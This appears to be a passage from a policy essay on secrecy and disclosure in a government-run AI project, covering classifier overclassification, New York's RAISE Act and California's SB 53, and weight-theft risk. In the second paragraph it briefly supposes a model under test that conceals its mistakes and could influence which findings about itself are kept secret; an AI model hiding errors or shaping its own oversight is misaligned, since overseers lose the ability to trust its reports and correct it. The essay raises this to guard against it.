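A program trained on old markings may learn to overclassify. Suppose the files contain 1,000 harmless passages, of which officials marked 300 Secret. A program that copied their decisions exactly would score perfectly against the old markings and keep classifying three harmless passages in ten. If staff accepted its suggestions, the results could become training data for the next version. Staff would have little reason to correct it, because an employee who overrode a Secret marking would take the blame for any harm.

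The developers could avoid some of this by training and testing the program on passages that independent readers had judged without seeing the original markings. The program should also cite the guide entry behind each suggestion and leave a passage unmarked if no entry applies. In an AI project, its best use would be to find the three sensitive pages in a 12-page risk report before anyone circulated it. The project should not let the model under test help decide which findings about it are secret, especially if one finding is that the model conceals its mistakes.

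### State publication laws

Some states now require AI developers to publish safety information. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 15 days to report incidents.

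These laws make publication the default, so a company needs a reason to leave something out. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why. An AI project could adopt the same rule for its own reports.

The state laws would probably not apply to a project that the federal government ran. States generally cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly consents, and a government programme has no annual revenue in the ordinary sense. A company working for the project might still have to publish a framework for its commercial models, but a state could not make it disclose classified information about the government's model.

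Congress could consent to state rules, as it has for air pollution, where federal facilities must generally follow them. Putting a similar duty in the law that funded the project would be simpler. Even without such a duty, the companies' earlier frameworks would remain public, and people could ask whether the project had kept, relaxed or dropped the thresholds in them.

### The cost of releasing too much

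Strict limits on secrecy could allow dangerous information to be published. A list that Congress wrote in 2027 could not name every dangerous discovery of 2028, and nobody can take back a published method for making a pathogen. This objection is stronger for AI than for most subjects because the technology changes quickly. The law could address much of this objection by letting the project classify something outside the list for 90 days, provided that it told Congress and the outside board, which could then extend the period.

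Reformers also reply that a smaller set of secrets is easier to guard. Blanton supports this by citing Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who thought the government had overreacted to alleged security breaches and made the laboratories less effective. This shows that too much security can harm research, but not that openness protects secrets. The Department of Energy's openness programme of the 1990s did not provide good evidence that it does, either.

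In an AI project, the security benefit of narrower secrecy would depend on how many people could reach the weights. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. With 2,000 such people, the chance that at least one steals them is about 86 per cent, and with 200 it is about 18 per cent. The project could limit access to 200 people and still classify everything else, so publishing its risk reports would not by itself make the weights safer. Publishing them could help indirectly by letting lawyers and risk analysts work outside the secure site, which would leave guards with fewer people to watch.

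The rule for doubtful cases should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Officials who were unsure whether a passage would help someone build a weapon would keep it secret while the board decided, but they would publish a legal opinion on the project's authority if they were unsure about it.
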